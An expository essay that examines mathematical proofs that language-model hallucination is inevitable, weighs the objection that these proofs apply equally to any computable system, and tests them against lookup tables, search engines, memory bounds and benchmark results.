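# Do proofs that hallucination is inevitable say anything specific about language models? The triviality objection

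## What the theorems prove and what the objection says

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continue a piece of text one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces, usually in the same fluent tone as its true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess at hard exam questions instead of admitting they are unsure. *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, an April 2024 article in Scientific American, opens with a federal judge fining a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief citing more than six cases that never took place.

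Most work on hallucination tries to make it rarer, but a handful of papers since 2024 give mathematical proofs that it can't be eliminated. These proofs are impossibility theorems, which show that no system of a stated kind can meet a stated standard. They use ideas much older than language models, including Georg Cantor's diagonal argument from around 1890, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on what programs cannot decide. Because of this history, some people raise the triviality objection. They say we learn nothing specific about language models from an argument that worked before they existed, since every finite or computable reasoner fails the same standard for the same reason.

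### A truth built to defeat a list

A proof about all language models at once has to leave out nearly everything that makes them language models. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), the best-known paper of the group, keeps only the inputs and outputs. It treats a trained model as a computable function, which is a rule from inputs to outputs that some program can carry out. Addition and alphabetizing a list of names are both computable functions. The paper also assumes that the function is total, meaning that the program finishes with an output for every input.

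The definition also needs a ground truth, a function f that gives the one correct output for every input. If h is a model and h<sup>[i]</sup> is the same model after i training examples, then h hallucinates with respect to f when, for every i, there is some input s such that h<sup>[i]</sup>(s) ≠ f(s). In other words, the model gets at least one of infinitely many possible inputs wrong at every stage of its training. An invented court case, a slip in arithmetic and a correct answer in unexpected wording all count the same, because f allows only one output per input.

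The diagonal argument then goes as follows. Suppose there are just three systems and three yes/no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | **yes** | no | yes |
| System B | no | **no** | yes |
| System C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

Read the bold cells down the diagonal and reverse each one. That gives no, yes, yes, and nothing prevents those from being the correct answers to three questions. A is now wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. (A also misses question 2 and C also misses question 1, but that is an accident of this table. The construction guarantees only the errors on the diagonal.)

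The trick guarantees a wrong answer only from the systems on the list. A fourth system that answered no, yes, yes would get every question right. We can make it fail too by adding a fourth question whose correct answer is the opposite of the one it gives. The list can go on forever, as long as there is a question for every system.

### From one error to infinitely many

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues extends this table to infinitely many rows and columns. For any collection of models that a program can list one after another, there is a computable ground truth on which every model in the collection, at every stage of its training, gives at least one wrong answer. The truth is computable because a program can find the correct answer to question k by running system k on question k and outputting something else. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem covers every current model because all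 of them finish in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and a program can list a collection that contains all functions of that sort.

Training cannot get around this result, because the proof treats each stage of training as a separate system with its own row. Model i after j examples occupies row k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, which is different for every pair of i and j. The truth differs from row k on question k. Since k is never smaller than j and the examples cover only questions 0 to j − 1, the model has not yet seen that question. Further training moves the model to a later row, which differs from the truth on another question it has not seen.

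Theorem 2 strengthens the result, since a single error among infinitely many questions might seem negligible. For any such collection, there is also a computable truth on which every model, at every stage, errs on infinitely many questions. This takes only a small change to the recipe: the correct answer to question k must now differ from the answers of all systems up to and including number k, not just system k's. System 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

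This recipe needs more than two possible answers. In the small table, the truth for question 3 would have to differ from yes, yes and no, so neither answer is available. Models that output whole strings of text avoid this problem because there is always another string. With yes/no questions, the systems can instead take turns in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on, with the truth always the opposite of the current system's answer. Every system gets infinitely many turns and so makes infinitely many errors. But each system's turns become rarer. System 1 comes up 45 times in the first thousand questions and 1,414 times in the first million, about 0.14 per cent. A system can therefore make infinitely many errors while its error rate shrinks towards zero.

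Theorem 3 drops the requirement of a list and covers any single computable model, however slow. One model makes a list of length one, so by the earlier theorems there is a computable truth on which it errs at every stage of training, and one on which it errs infinitely often at every stage. The truth now varies with the model. This is unavoidable, because any computable truth is computed by some program, and that program, counted as a model, makes no mistakes on it. Xu and colleagues prove only that every computable system errs on some computable truth. By contrast, they also prove in an appendix that for any family of total computable functions that a program can list, some model learns each member perfectly from finitely many examples.

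The paper draws two conclusions. First, no model can prevent its own hallucinations, so asking a model to reason step by step or check its work may reduce errors but cannot eliminate them. Second, because the formal world is "a part of the real world", nobody can eliminate hallucination in real models either. The theorem alone does not establish the second conclusion. Its proof constructs a function that a given model gets wrong, but does not show that the questions people ask a chatbot ever correspond to such a function.

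*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that pick their words at random according to probabilities, as real chatbots usually do. For each model, it picks a question, finds the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, and declares every answer correct except that one. If there are N possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/N, so the model errs on its "nemesis" question with at least that probability. This guarantee is very weak when N is large.

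### Halting and Gödel

The second family of proofs starts from a truth that no program can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually finishes on a given input or runs for ever. If a program H could always decide this, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P finishes when its input is its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot always decide halting. Any computable system that must answer yes or no to every question about halting therefore gets some of them wrong. The truth here is the same for every system tested, whereas Xu and colleagues construct theirs from the system being tested.

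Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, apply this kind of reasoning to every stage of a model's work, from collecting the training data to checking the finished answer. Their central step relies on the fact that a transformer, the network design behind most current chatbots, can simulate any computer program. A method for predicting whether a transformer will stop generating text would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. They infer that a model cannot predict or check its output before generating it, and so may generate falsehoods. They use similar reductions to argue that no procedure can always retrieve the right fact, identify the user's intention, or correct a finished answer. For the training data, they adapt Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "this statement has no proof", into one that amounts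 to "there are true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If a model outputs this sentence and it is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count an unverifiable output as a hallucination too.

Both halves of the argument have a weakness. The undecidability of halting in general does not show that a particular model errs, because a model that replied to every prompt with "two and two make four" would run on the same kind of machine as any other and never produce a falsehood. The Gödel-like sentence, if true, correctly states that the training data leave something out, so it counts as a hallucination only under a definition that includes unsupported truths.

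### The objection and its three claims

Soon after their paper appeared, Xu and two colleagues restated its result in an e-mail to Scientific American: for any LLM "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn", and there it will inevitably hallucinate. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said the proof seemed accurate. But he thought its conclusion, that certain difficult problems will always stump computers, was too broad to give much insight into why specific confabulations happen. His objection is in effect that the result applies to any computer, not only to language models. He added that the trouble is more widespread than the proof shows, because models also err on simple requests.

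"It applies to everything" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

Claim (a) is that the proof holds of every computable system. A reader can check this by the substitution test, replacing "language model" in the proof with the name of another system and seeing whether every step still holds. The papers themselves largely concede the claim. Xu and colleagues define a model by its inputs and outputs alone. Banerjee and colleagues close by extending their arguments to any abstraction for which halting is undecidable, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the first two theorems, attributes inevitable hallucination to "any learning system operating over open-ended domains". Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, is blunter, calling the case where a system must always answer yes or no a trivial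 fact of classical computability theory and noting that the argument is the same whether the system is neural, symbolic, statistical or rule-based. Bowen Xu (2025), a different Xu, argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that people cannot solve these problems either, "for the same reasons". Whether the proof covers people depends on whether they are computable systems in the required sense.

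Claim (b) is that the theorems therefore do not explain why language models err. This does not follow from their generality alone, since a general principle can still explain single cases. Gravity acts on every body and still explains why a particular cup fell off a particular table. Claim (b) has better support in the fact that the theorems guarantee an error somewhere but do not show how often errors occur or which ordinary questions lead to them. A diagonal table does not help explain why ChatGPT made up court cases for a lawyer in New York. Atsushi Suzuki's slides, *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, present a paper he wrote with three colleagues, whose subtitle is claim (b) almost word for word: the "innate" inevitability of hallucinations "cannot explain practical LLM issues". The paper itself, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025),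 proves, as Bowen Xu summarises it, that good enough data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though some errors remain on an infinite set of inputs. If that is right, frequent errors in practice must come from the data or the algorithms.

Some of the best evidence for (b) comes from experiments that Xu and colleagues ran between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked five models, including two versions of GPT-4, to list every string of a given length in the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model that runs in polynomial time must fail from some length on. But all five had failed by length 7, which Xu and colleagues called surprising. The complete answer at that length is 128 strings, or 896 characters, far less than the models had room to write. All five also failed to return the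 fifth character of a string once the strings were 256 characters long, although that task is within reach according to the paper's appendix. Those models are old, and current ones may pass both tests. Even so, the failures came well before any limit in the theorems could have caused them, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems that models can solve.

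Claim (c) is that the theorems have no bearing on language models at all. Neither Kambhampati nor Imamura goes that far, and (c) does not follow from the phrase "applies to everything", though it is easy to think it does. If every computable system errs on some truth, then so will the next model that a company releases, and anyone who accepts (a) has already accepted this. Reaching (c) requires a further premise, perhaps that a fact about a thing matters only if it distinguishes the thing from others, or that the guaranteed errors fall on questions nobody will ever ask. Both are open to dispute. The theorems of Xu and colleagues refute an engineer's promise to remove every error on every computable task by adding parameters or having the model check its own answers, even if a database would fail the same test. A reader can settle (a) by checking a proof line by line. Because (c) covers every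 use that anyone might make of the result, one good use is enough to refute it.

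## Read off what each proof assumes about the system

We can settle claim (a), that the proofs hold for every computable system, by listing the properties of a language model that each proof needs. A proof covers every system with the properties on its list, whether or not the system is a language model.

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues assumes three things about the system. The model must always finish, because the proof uses each system's output to define the correct answer to its question, and a system that ran forever would leave its question without one. The model must be computable, because the program that works out the correct answers has to run it. A program must also be able to list the models and their training states, so that each state gets its own question.

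The proof also assumes that a model's state after j training examples depends only on those j examples. This keeps the construction from being circular, since the models learn from the truth and the truth is defined using the models. When the program that defines the truth reaches question k, it has already fixed every answer that system k could have learned from, so it can train system k, run it and contradict it. The assumption doesn't require training to improve the model, so a program that discards its examples satisfies it as well as GPT-4 does.

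The last assumption is that the model must answer. The formal definition allows one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion. They write that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, the diagonal argument can be used to contradict that answer. Under this relaxed rule, a model that refuses every question does not hallucinate.

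No step in the proofs mentions words, training on text or transformers. Xu and colleagues describe tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), next-token probabilities and the transformer in an appendix. But when they define a model, they choose to "ignore all the implementation details of an LLM", and the proofs don't use those details. Their only factual premise about real language models is that the models run in polynomial time, which is also true of most everyday software.

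The paper also states a restriction that its proof does not use. According to the paper, Theorem 3 doesn't apply to models that consult a search engine, a database or hand-written rules, because such models get information about the truth from sources other than training examples. But a model together with a fixed database is still a total computable function, and Theorem 3 covers all such functions. The exemption works only if someone puts the right answers into the database after the ground truth is chosen.

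Imamura also treats a system's internal architecture as irrelevant. His own theorem limits what a system can answer when it may abstain. He considers it a standard result that a system forced to answer yes or no cannot always be right, and he traces this to papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing from the 1930s. To prove it, let A be a set of numbers that no program can compute, such as the code numbers of all the programs that eventually finish. A computable system that correctly answered every question of the form "Is x in A?" would be a program that computes A, so no such system exists.

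*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* presents the same generality as a strength. Its theorems hold for transformers, older recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer rival design), regardless of training or prompting. They also hold for a second model that checks the first one's answers. Both attitudes are reasonable. Because the theorems are so general, a company can't escape them by replacing the transformer, but nobody can learn from them what is wrong with transformers either.

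The generality is easy to overstate, though. The first proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that a program can list all computable models, and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* makes the same claim. But no program can list exactly the programs that always finish, as the diagonal argument shows. If one could, another program could use the list to compute a truth that differs from each listed program's answer on some question. This second program would always finish, so it would be on the list, and its answer to some question would have to differ from itself.

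*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* contains a second slip, in its proof that every model errs infinitely often. The proof chooses the correct answer to question k to contradict model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so an answer is chosen to contradict each model only once. The theorem is still true, and taking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on repairs the proof.

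### One truth for each system, or one truth for all

An examiner who knows a student well can usually write an exam that this student fails, but writing one exam that every student fails is much harder. Similarly, "for every system there is a truth it gets wrong" is a weaker claim than "there is a truth that every system gets wrong". The two claims differ in the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers.

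Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues is the weaker claim, because its ground truth varies with the model. Another program could in principle get all of that truth right. The theorem therefore allows each model to have a different part of the truth that it cannot learn. The e-mail to Scientific American, about a part of the real world that an LLM cannot learn, may suggest that this part is the same for all models.

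Theorem 1 lies in between, since it gives one truth for a whole list of models. That truth is always too hard for any model on the list to compute. If the list contains every polynomial-time program, for instance, computing the truth takes more than polynomial time, because otherwise a program on the list would compute it.

The stronger claim is Theorem 8 of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suzuki and his colleagues put all computable systems in order, for example by a code number for the text of each program. Such an order exists as a mathematical object even though no program can print it. They then reuse the recipe from Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues, with the first unused string in a fixed order as the correct answer:

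f(s<sub>i</sub>) = the first string different from h<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), h<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), …, h<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)

System k answers question k and every later question wrongly, so under this single truth every computable system gets at most finitely many answers right. The truth itself is not computable. If a program computed it, that program would be system k for some k, and its answer to question k would have to be both right and wrong.

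Suzuki and colleagues use a ground truth that no program can compute. They argue that nobody can guarantee that the correct answers to natural-language questions form a computable function, so a worst-case theorem shouldn't assume it. They have a point, but their ground truth is strange. Its answers depend on the outputs of every program, in an order that no program can produce, so nobody could use it to grade answers.

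Halting is also a single truth on which every computable system errs for infinitely many programs, and it is far less artificial. People do ask whether a given program will finish, and often somebody can work out the answer. If a system were wrong about only finitely many programs, somebody could put the correct answers for those in a table, look there first, and use the system for everything else. The result would decide halting for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

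*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* adapts this proof to chatbots that sample their answers from a probability distribution. If a model gave the correct answer a probability above one half on all but finitely many programs, an algorithm could again decide halting by choosing the model's likelier answer and looking up the exceptions in a table.

| Result | What the proof assumes about the system | Systems covered | The truth |
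|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | Always finishes, must answer, appears on a list that a program can produce | Everything on the list, such as all polynomial-time programs | One computable truth per list |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Computable, always finishes, must answer | Any computable system | A computable truth for each system |
| Suzuki and colleagues, Theorem 8 | Computable, always finishes, must answer | All computable systems at once | One truth that no program can compute |
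| Imamura, forced answers | Computable, always replies yes or no | All computable systems at once | Any yes/no truth that no program can compute, such as halting |
| *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, halting | Computes a probability for each answer | All such systems at once | Halting |
| Xu and colleagues, listing strings | Runs in polynomial time | Anything with that time limit | All strings of length n |

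### Limits on time

The last row belongs to a narrower group of claims, about what a system can do on computable tasks in a limited time. Xu and colleagues list several such tasks that are beyond polynomial-time systems. Some of these results depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. One example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target. The result for listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet depends on no conjecture, because the answer has 2<sup>n</sup> entries and writing them takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

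The limit comes from the size of the answer, so it applies to people and printers too. A person writing one string a second without sleeping would need 34 years for n = 30. Doubling the speed adds only one letter to the length of the strings they could finish in the same time.

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) try to derive a limit from the transformer itself. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so the work for a text of N tokens grows roughly as N² × d, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This work doesn't depend on how hard the question is. On their set-up, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any input of 17 tokens. They infer that a model will unavoidably hallucinate on tasks that need more steps than N² × d.

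This premise, unlike the earlier ones, is about transformers, but the argument has several gaps. The N² × d figure covers one pass over the text, and a chatbot makes a new pass for each token it writes. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, can therefore do far more work on the same prompt. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step has the same bound and that models' token budgets are much too small for many complex tasks. The second reply is correct for hard enough tasks, but it depends on token budgets and doesn't follow from the N² × d formula alone.

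Their examples are also weaker than they look. One is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers), which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. But the two matrices fill at least 2n² of the prompt's N tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, and the task fits inside the limit. Another is finding how many strings of length k exist, which they treat as no easier than listing them. Counting them takes only a short multiplication. With two letters and length 30, there are 1,073,741,824 strings. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the computation, which is not how most people use the word.

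Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), which shows that computers given enough extra time can solve problems they couldn't solve otherwise. The theorem applies to any machine that stops after a set number of steps, and only the number of steps is specific to the transformer. A correct time limit would still be more informative than the computability theorems, because it would give the problem size at which a given system must fail, which can differ between systems.

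### Where five models actually failed

If time limits caused the errors that people see, models should fail near those limits. Experiments that Xu and colleagues ran in 2023 and 2024 allow a rough check. They used five models: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5, and two versions of GPT-4. Each model had three attempts to list all strings of a given length, and passed if any attempt contained every correct string and no others, with repeats allowed. The prompt forbade the models to reply with a script.

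With the letters a and b, Llama 2 managed strings of length 2, Llama 3 length 3 and GPT-3.5 length 5. Both versions of GPT-4 managed length 6 and failed at length 7. Even Llama 2 could handle 4,096 tokens of text, and GPT-4 Turbo could handle 128,000.

GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 strings of length 5 in the letters a, b and c. That answer is 1,215 characters long, longer than the 896-character answer it failed to produce with two letters. It then failed the same task with x, y and z, even though no limit on time or computability depends on the choice of letters.

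Xu and colleagues correctly call these failures consistent with their theory. But the theory implies only that every polynomial-time system fails at some length, so the experiment couldn't have counted against the theorem. A model that broke down at length 20 would have been just as consistent with it.

Their test of order is further from its theorem. Theorem 4 concerns a model that has learned the order of some strings and must then compare two new ones. Whatever the model answers, the proof puts the new strings in the opposite order. Nobody could do better than guess, since the examples give no information about the new strings. In the experiment, however, the examples gave the order of the numbers from 0 to 8, or 0 to 16, written in a code of a's and b's. Half of the tests asked about pairs that the examples did not compare directly but whose order followed from them (if x comes before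 y and y before z, then x comes before z). The other tests involved numbers outside the examples, and there a model could pass by answering "unknown" every time. All five models failed every version, although passing required no knowledge that the theorem rules out.

In the third experiment, models had to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, a task that is learnable under their theory. Each model saw five worked examples with 16-character strings, and passed if it got five new strings right in at least one of three runs. The models did well on the first character, but Llama 2 failed on the second. Only Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo passed on the fifth, and only with strings of 16 and 64 characters, although finding the fifth character takes five steps however long the string is. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few examples of counting and indexing,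 or that the models fell short of what they could do in theory.

These results support claim (b), that the theorems do not explain why language models err, at least for the errors in these tests. The sample is small, with five old models, and the pass mark doesn't show how close each attempt came. One plausible cause of the errors would be specific to systems of this kind. A language model usually receives text as tokens of several letters each, so the fifth letter isn't a separate item in its input. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark for the effect of this splitting, tests models on counting and locating letters inside single words, which is easy for people when the words are short but often hard for models.

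Newer benchmarks test related tasks rather than repeating the old ones. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), models had to extract the text at a given character position in a document of 200 to 500 words. Across 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the best score was 6.75 per cent, from GPT-OSS-20B, and most of the others scored 0.5 per cent or less. *SyntaxBench* describes the task as beyond every model evaluated. A program of a few lines can do it by counting, so no theorem about computable systems rules it out. The named models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and have up to about 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

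*CombEval* (2026) does test commercial systems, asking them to count arrangements of objects without listing them. Even the best closed models had trouble, especially when some objects were identical or the order had to follow complicated rules. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests an earlier generation, which failed more often at tasks such as counting words as the text grew longer, though the extra length made the tasks more tedious without making them harder in kind. The paper suggests that the models may have missed a piece of information or made a mistake in one of the many steps.

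*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) is the most useful of these for claim (b), because it compares 90 pairs of runs, each with the same trained model with reasoning on and off. Some models that could track 10 to 15 items in a sequence without reasoning could track 70 to 85 with reasoning and a larger token budget. Others used up all 32,768 tokens on sequences of 40 to 100 items, about ten times what going through the items one by one would take. Both settings are computable, so the theorems of Xu and colleagues apply equally to each and cannot explain the difference between them.

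## Try the proof on a database and a search engine

The assumptions behind Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues are so easy to meet that even a lookup table meets them. The table stores pairs of questions and answers. Given a question, it returns the stored answer, or a blank if it has no entry. To train the table, we add each example as a new pair.

The table can take the language model's place in the proof. It always finishes, because it returns a blank when an entry is missing instead of searching forever. A program can run it, and its contents after j examples depend only on those examples. The list of systems can be this one table at every stage of its training, so row j of the diagonal is the table after j examples.

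The proof also needs a rule for contradicting an output. Xu and colleagues suggest putting all strings in a fixed order and taking the one that follows the output. Suppose the order begins with the blank, then "a", then "b". The untrained table returns a blank for question 0, so the correct answer to question 0 is "a". After one example the table contains that answer but has nothing for question 1, so it returns a blank again and the correct answer to question 1 is also "a". The same thing happens at every later stage.

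To defeat the table, the proof therefore makes "a" the correct answer to every question. After a million examples, all with the answer "a", the table still returns a blank for the next question. It gets infinitely many questions wrong at every stage, as in Theorem 2, although a one-line program would answer them all correctly.

So the proof works for lookup tables, and claim (a) holds for them. But each of these errors is a blank rather than a false statement, and it counts as an error only because the definition includes any output other than the correct one.

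### When only false statements count

Suppose an output is an error only if it asserts something false. The proof can still choose a correct answer that differs from the blank, but the blank is no longer an error. A table whose entries are all correct therefore never errs, however long the list of questions. Xu and colleagues offer a fallback for models that may refuse, but it doesn't help here because it applies only to systems that sometimes answer a question outside their training data.

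If the table instead replies "no" whenever it has no entry, the proof works under both definitions. A club does the same when it treats anyone missing from its membership list as a non-member. The correct answer to the next question without an entry could be "yes", and the table would then assert something false. The result depends on whether a system answers beyond its entries, which both databases and language models can do.

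Kalai and colleagues use systems of this sort to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. One of their error-free systems always outputs "I don't know". Another repeats passages from an error-free training text. The most useful one combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for anything it can't answer. They don't offer these as good language models. The first two fail at a base model's basic task of matching the distribution of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that any base model that never errs must be badly calibrated.

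The calculator shows where the two papers differ. Nobody stored the answer to 3 + 8, so the system answers a question outside its data, and Xu and colleagues write that any model that does this "will hallucinate in some formal world". That is correct, but in that world the correct output for "3 + 8" is something other than 11. Their ground truth can be any computable function from strings to strings, including one that gets arithmetic wrong by our standards. Kalai and colleagues keep the truth fixed and ask whether some system can avoid errors on it.

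| System | Any output except the correct one is an error | Only false statements are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Table that returns a blank when it has no entry | Errs on some truth | Never errs if its entries are correct |
| Table that replies "no" when it has no entry | Errs on some truth | Errs on some truth |
| System that always outputs "I don't know" | Errs on some truth | Never errs |
| Correct database and calculator, otherwise "I don't know" | Errs on some truth | Never errs if the truth includes ordinary arithmetic |

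### What would count as a search engine's error

A search engine is harder to test because its output contains few claims. It returns a list of pages, and the reader decides whether to believe them. We could define one correct list of results for each query and count every other list as an error. Theorem 3 would then apply, because the engine's program and its index (its stored record of the pages) together form a total computable function. But two different lists can be equally good, and few people would call an engine wrong for returning one instead of the other.

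Whether a search engine errs depends on the definition of error. If an error is a result that doesn't contain the words in the query, an engine that matches words exactly can always avoid errors, because it can easily check a page for a word. If an error is a result that contains a false statement, the engine errs whenever it returns such a page, but by that definition a library errs too. Failing to return a page that would have helped is an omission, like the blank in the table. The message "no results found" is true of the index but may be false if a reader takes it to describe the whole web.

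The diagonal argument has a definite answer to contradict when the search engine prints one above the links, or when a language model reads the pages and writes one. Kalai and colleagues report that search reduces hallucinations in language models but give two reasons it doesn't eliminate them. When a search fails to settle a question, the usual way of scoring tests still rewards a guess over "I don't know". Search also may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word, where the information is already in the question.

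### Ten bits and eleven questions

Limited memory can force errors, and proving this doesn't require a diagonal argument. A ten-bit store has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states, and any fixed rule for answering a list of questions gives one set of answers per state. Eleven yes/no questions have 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible sets of answers, so the store can't produce at least 1,024 of them. If the correct set is one of those, the store gets at least one answer wrong.

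This argument assumes nothing about training or computability, and it holds for a table, a neural network or marks on paper. It also shows how far a store falls short. A ten-bit store that records the first ten answers and always replies "no" to the eleventh question makes at most one mistake. With 30 questions, ten bits can produce fewer than one in a million of the possible sets of answers. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, so neither it nor a disk of that size can hold the answers to two trillion unrelated yes/no questions.

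The answers must be unrelated, because a pattern saves memory. If all eleven answers are "yes", a program can produce them without storing any. A store with ten bits can also avoid a wrong answer by abstaining, since it can answer ten questions correctly and return a blank for the eleventh.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* makes a similar argument about text. If a model reproduces a long random string in reply to a short question, the model and the question together describe that string. The model therefore can't reproduce a string this way if the string has no description that short. The paper suggests that this limit is perhaps the most common in practice, and gives the example of asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of *1984* word for word. The proof shows that every model has some string it can't reproduce this way, but it doesn't show that a paragraph of *1984*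 is such a string.

Conversely, eleven bits are enough for eleven yes/no questions, and a large enough table can be perfect on any finite list. Xu and colleagues ask whether some training procedure can reach, for every truth, a stage with no errors. On a finite list, a lookup table does so once it has seen every question, so their negative answer requires infinitely many questions. In practice, a finite list can also be too long for any table to store. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and no table could hold an answer for each.

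### The price of a smaller memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) work out how much memory a system needs to achieve a given error rate. Their system must recognize n facts, which follow no pattern, among a much larger number of plausible statements. Any statement outside the n facts counts as false, so errors can't be attributed to facts the system was never taught.

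Their theorem covers Bloom filters, which are ordinary data structures from 1970 that report whether an item belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter uses little memory, never misses an item in the set, and sometimes replies "yes" for an item outside it. In other words, it is a part of many databases that makes false statements by design. If it is to accept a false item with probability ε, the least memory it needs is

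log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per stored fact.

This comes to about 6.6 bits per fact for a false "yes" rate of 1 per cent, and about 20 bits for a rate of one in a million. Halving the rate takes one more bit per fact. Letting the system forget some facts saves a little memory. A system that recognizes 90 per cent of its facts and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false statements needs about 5.5 bits per fact under their general formula.

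The same theorem applies to a language model that assigns each statement a probability of being true. Guo and Li score these probabilities by logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily and resembles the loss used to train language models. They prove that a model short of memory scores best by being confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods, rather than by forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. They found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings, and in larger language models further trained on made-up identity numbers and real ISBNs.

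The theorem's setting is idealized, and models in use are not optimal compressors of patternless facts. But the result suggests why a shortage of memory might lead to confident falsehoods rather than blanks, a question the diagonal theorems leave open. It does so even though it also applies to a data structure more than fifty years old.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* uses the lookup table again, this time to prove a positive theorem. Suzuki and his colleagues call their version the Rote Memorizer. It stores its training examples in a dictionary, returns the stored answer to any question it has seen, and returns an empty string otherwise. A question can have several acceptable answers, but the empty string counts as an error unless it is one of them.

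They then measure the probability of an error on a question drawn at random from those that people ask, instead of counting the questions that go wrong. They prove that, with enough training examples, the memorizer meets any target for this probability, such as 1 per cent. An unlucky training set could still make it miss the target, but more examples can make that risk as small as desired. This holds for every distribution of questions and for every truth, including truths that no program can compute. The examples must have correct answers and come from the same distribution as the later questions.

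The proof starts by setting a length that few questions exceed, so that wrong answers to all the longer ones would make up only half of the permitted error. There are finitely many shorter questions, so enough random examples will include all of them except a few that people rarely ask, and wrong answers to those make up less than the other half.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about infinitely many errors, because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose question i, counting from 0, is asked with probability 2<sup>−(i+1)</sup>. Question 0 then makes up half of all queries, question 1 a quarter, and so on. A system that fails on question 20 and every later one makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one answer in a million.

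Guaranteeing a low error probability can take an enormous amount of training data. Suppose questions are written with 26 letters and a space, and 99.5 per cent of them have at most 20 characters. To keep the error probability below 1 per cent, with a 1 per cent risk of failure because of an unlucky training set, the bound in the proof requires about 1.7 × 10<sup>34</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, unless the amount of training data grows exponentially with the length of the questions, every training method has some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions on which its average error probability is at least one half.

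They point out that the worst case allows truths with no structure, while real language has structure that a model can exploit. That seems right, but it weakens their conclusion that practical hallucinations come from the data or the algorithm and not from an innate limit. If the data needed to fix the errors can't exist, blaming the data gives an engineer little to act on. Their theorem also concerns the average over a fixed distribution of questions, so it guarantees nothing when someone looks for questions that a system gets wrong.

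The triviality objection can also be raised against the positive theorem as an argument about language models. Suzuki and colleagues prove the theorem with a dictionary, which they don't recommend using in practice.

### What abstention costs

A system can avoid every false answer by abstaining on every question, so Imamura asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. He calls the questions that get a definite reply the system's coverage. He proves that, for certain sets of yes/no questions, no computable system that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" can cover the whole set without an error.

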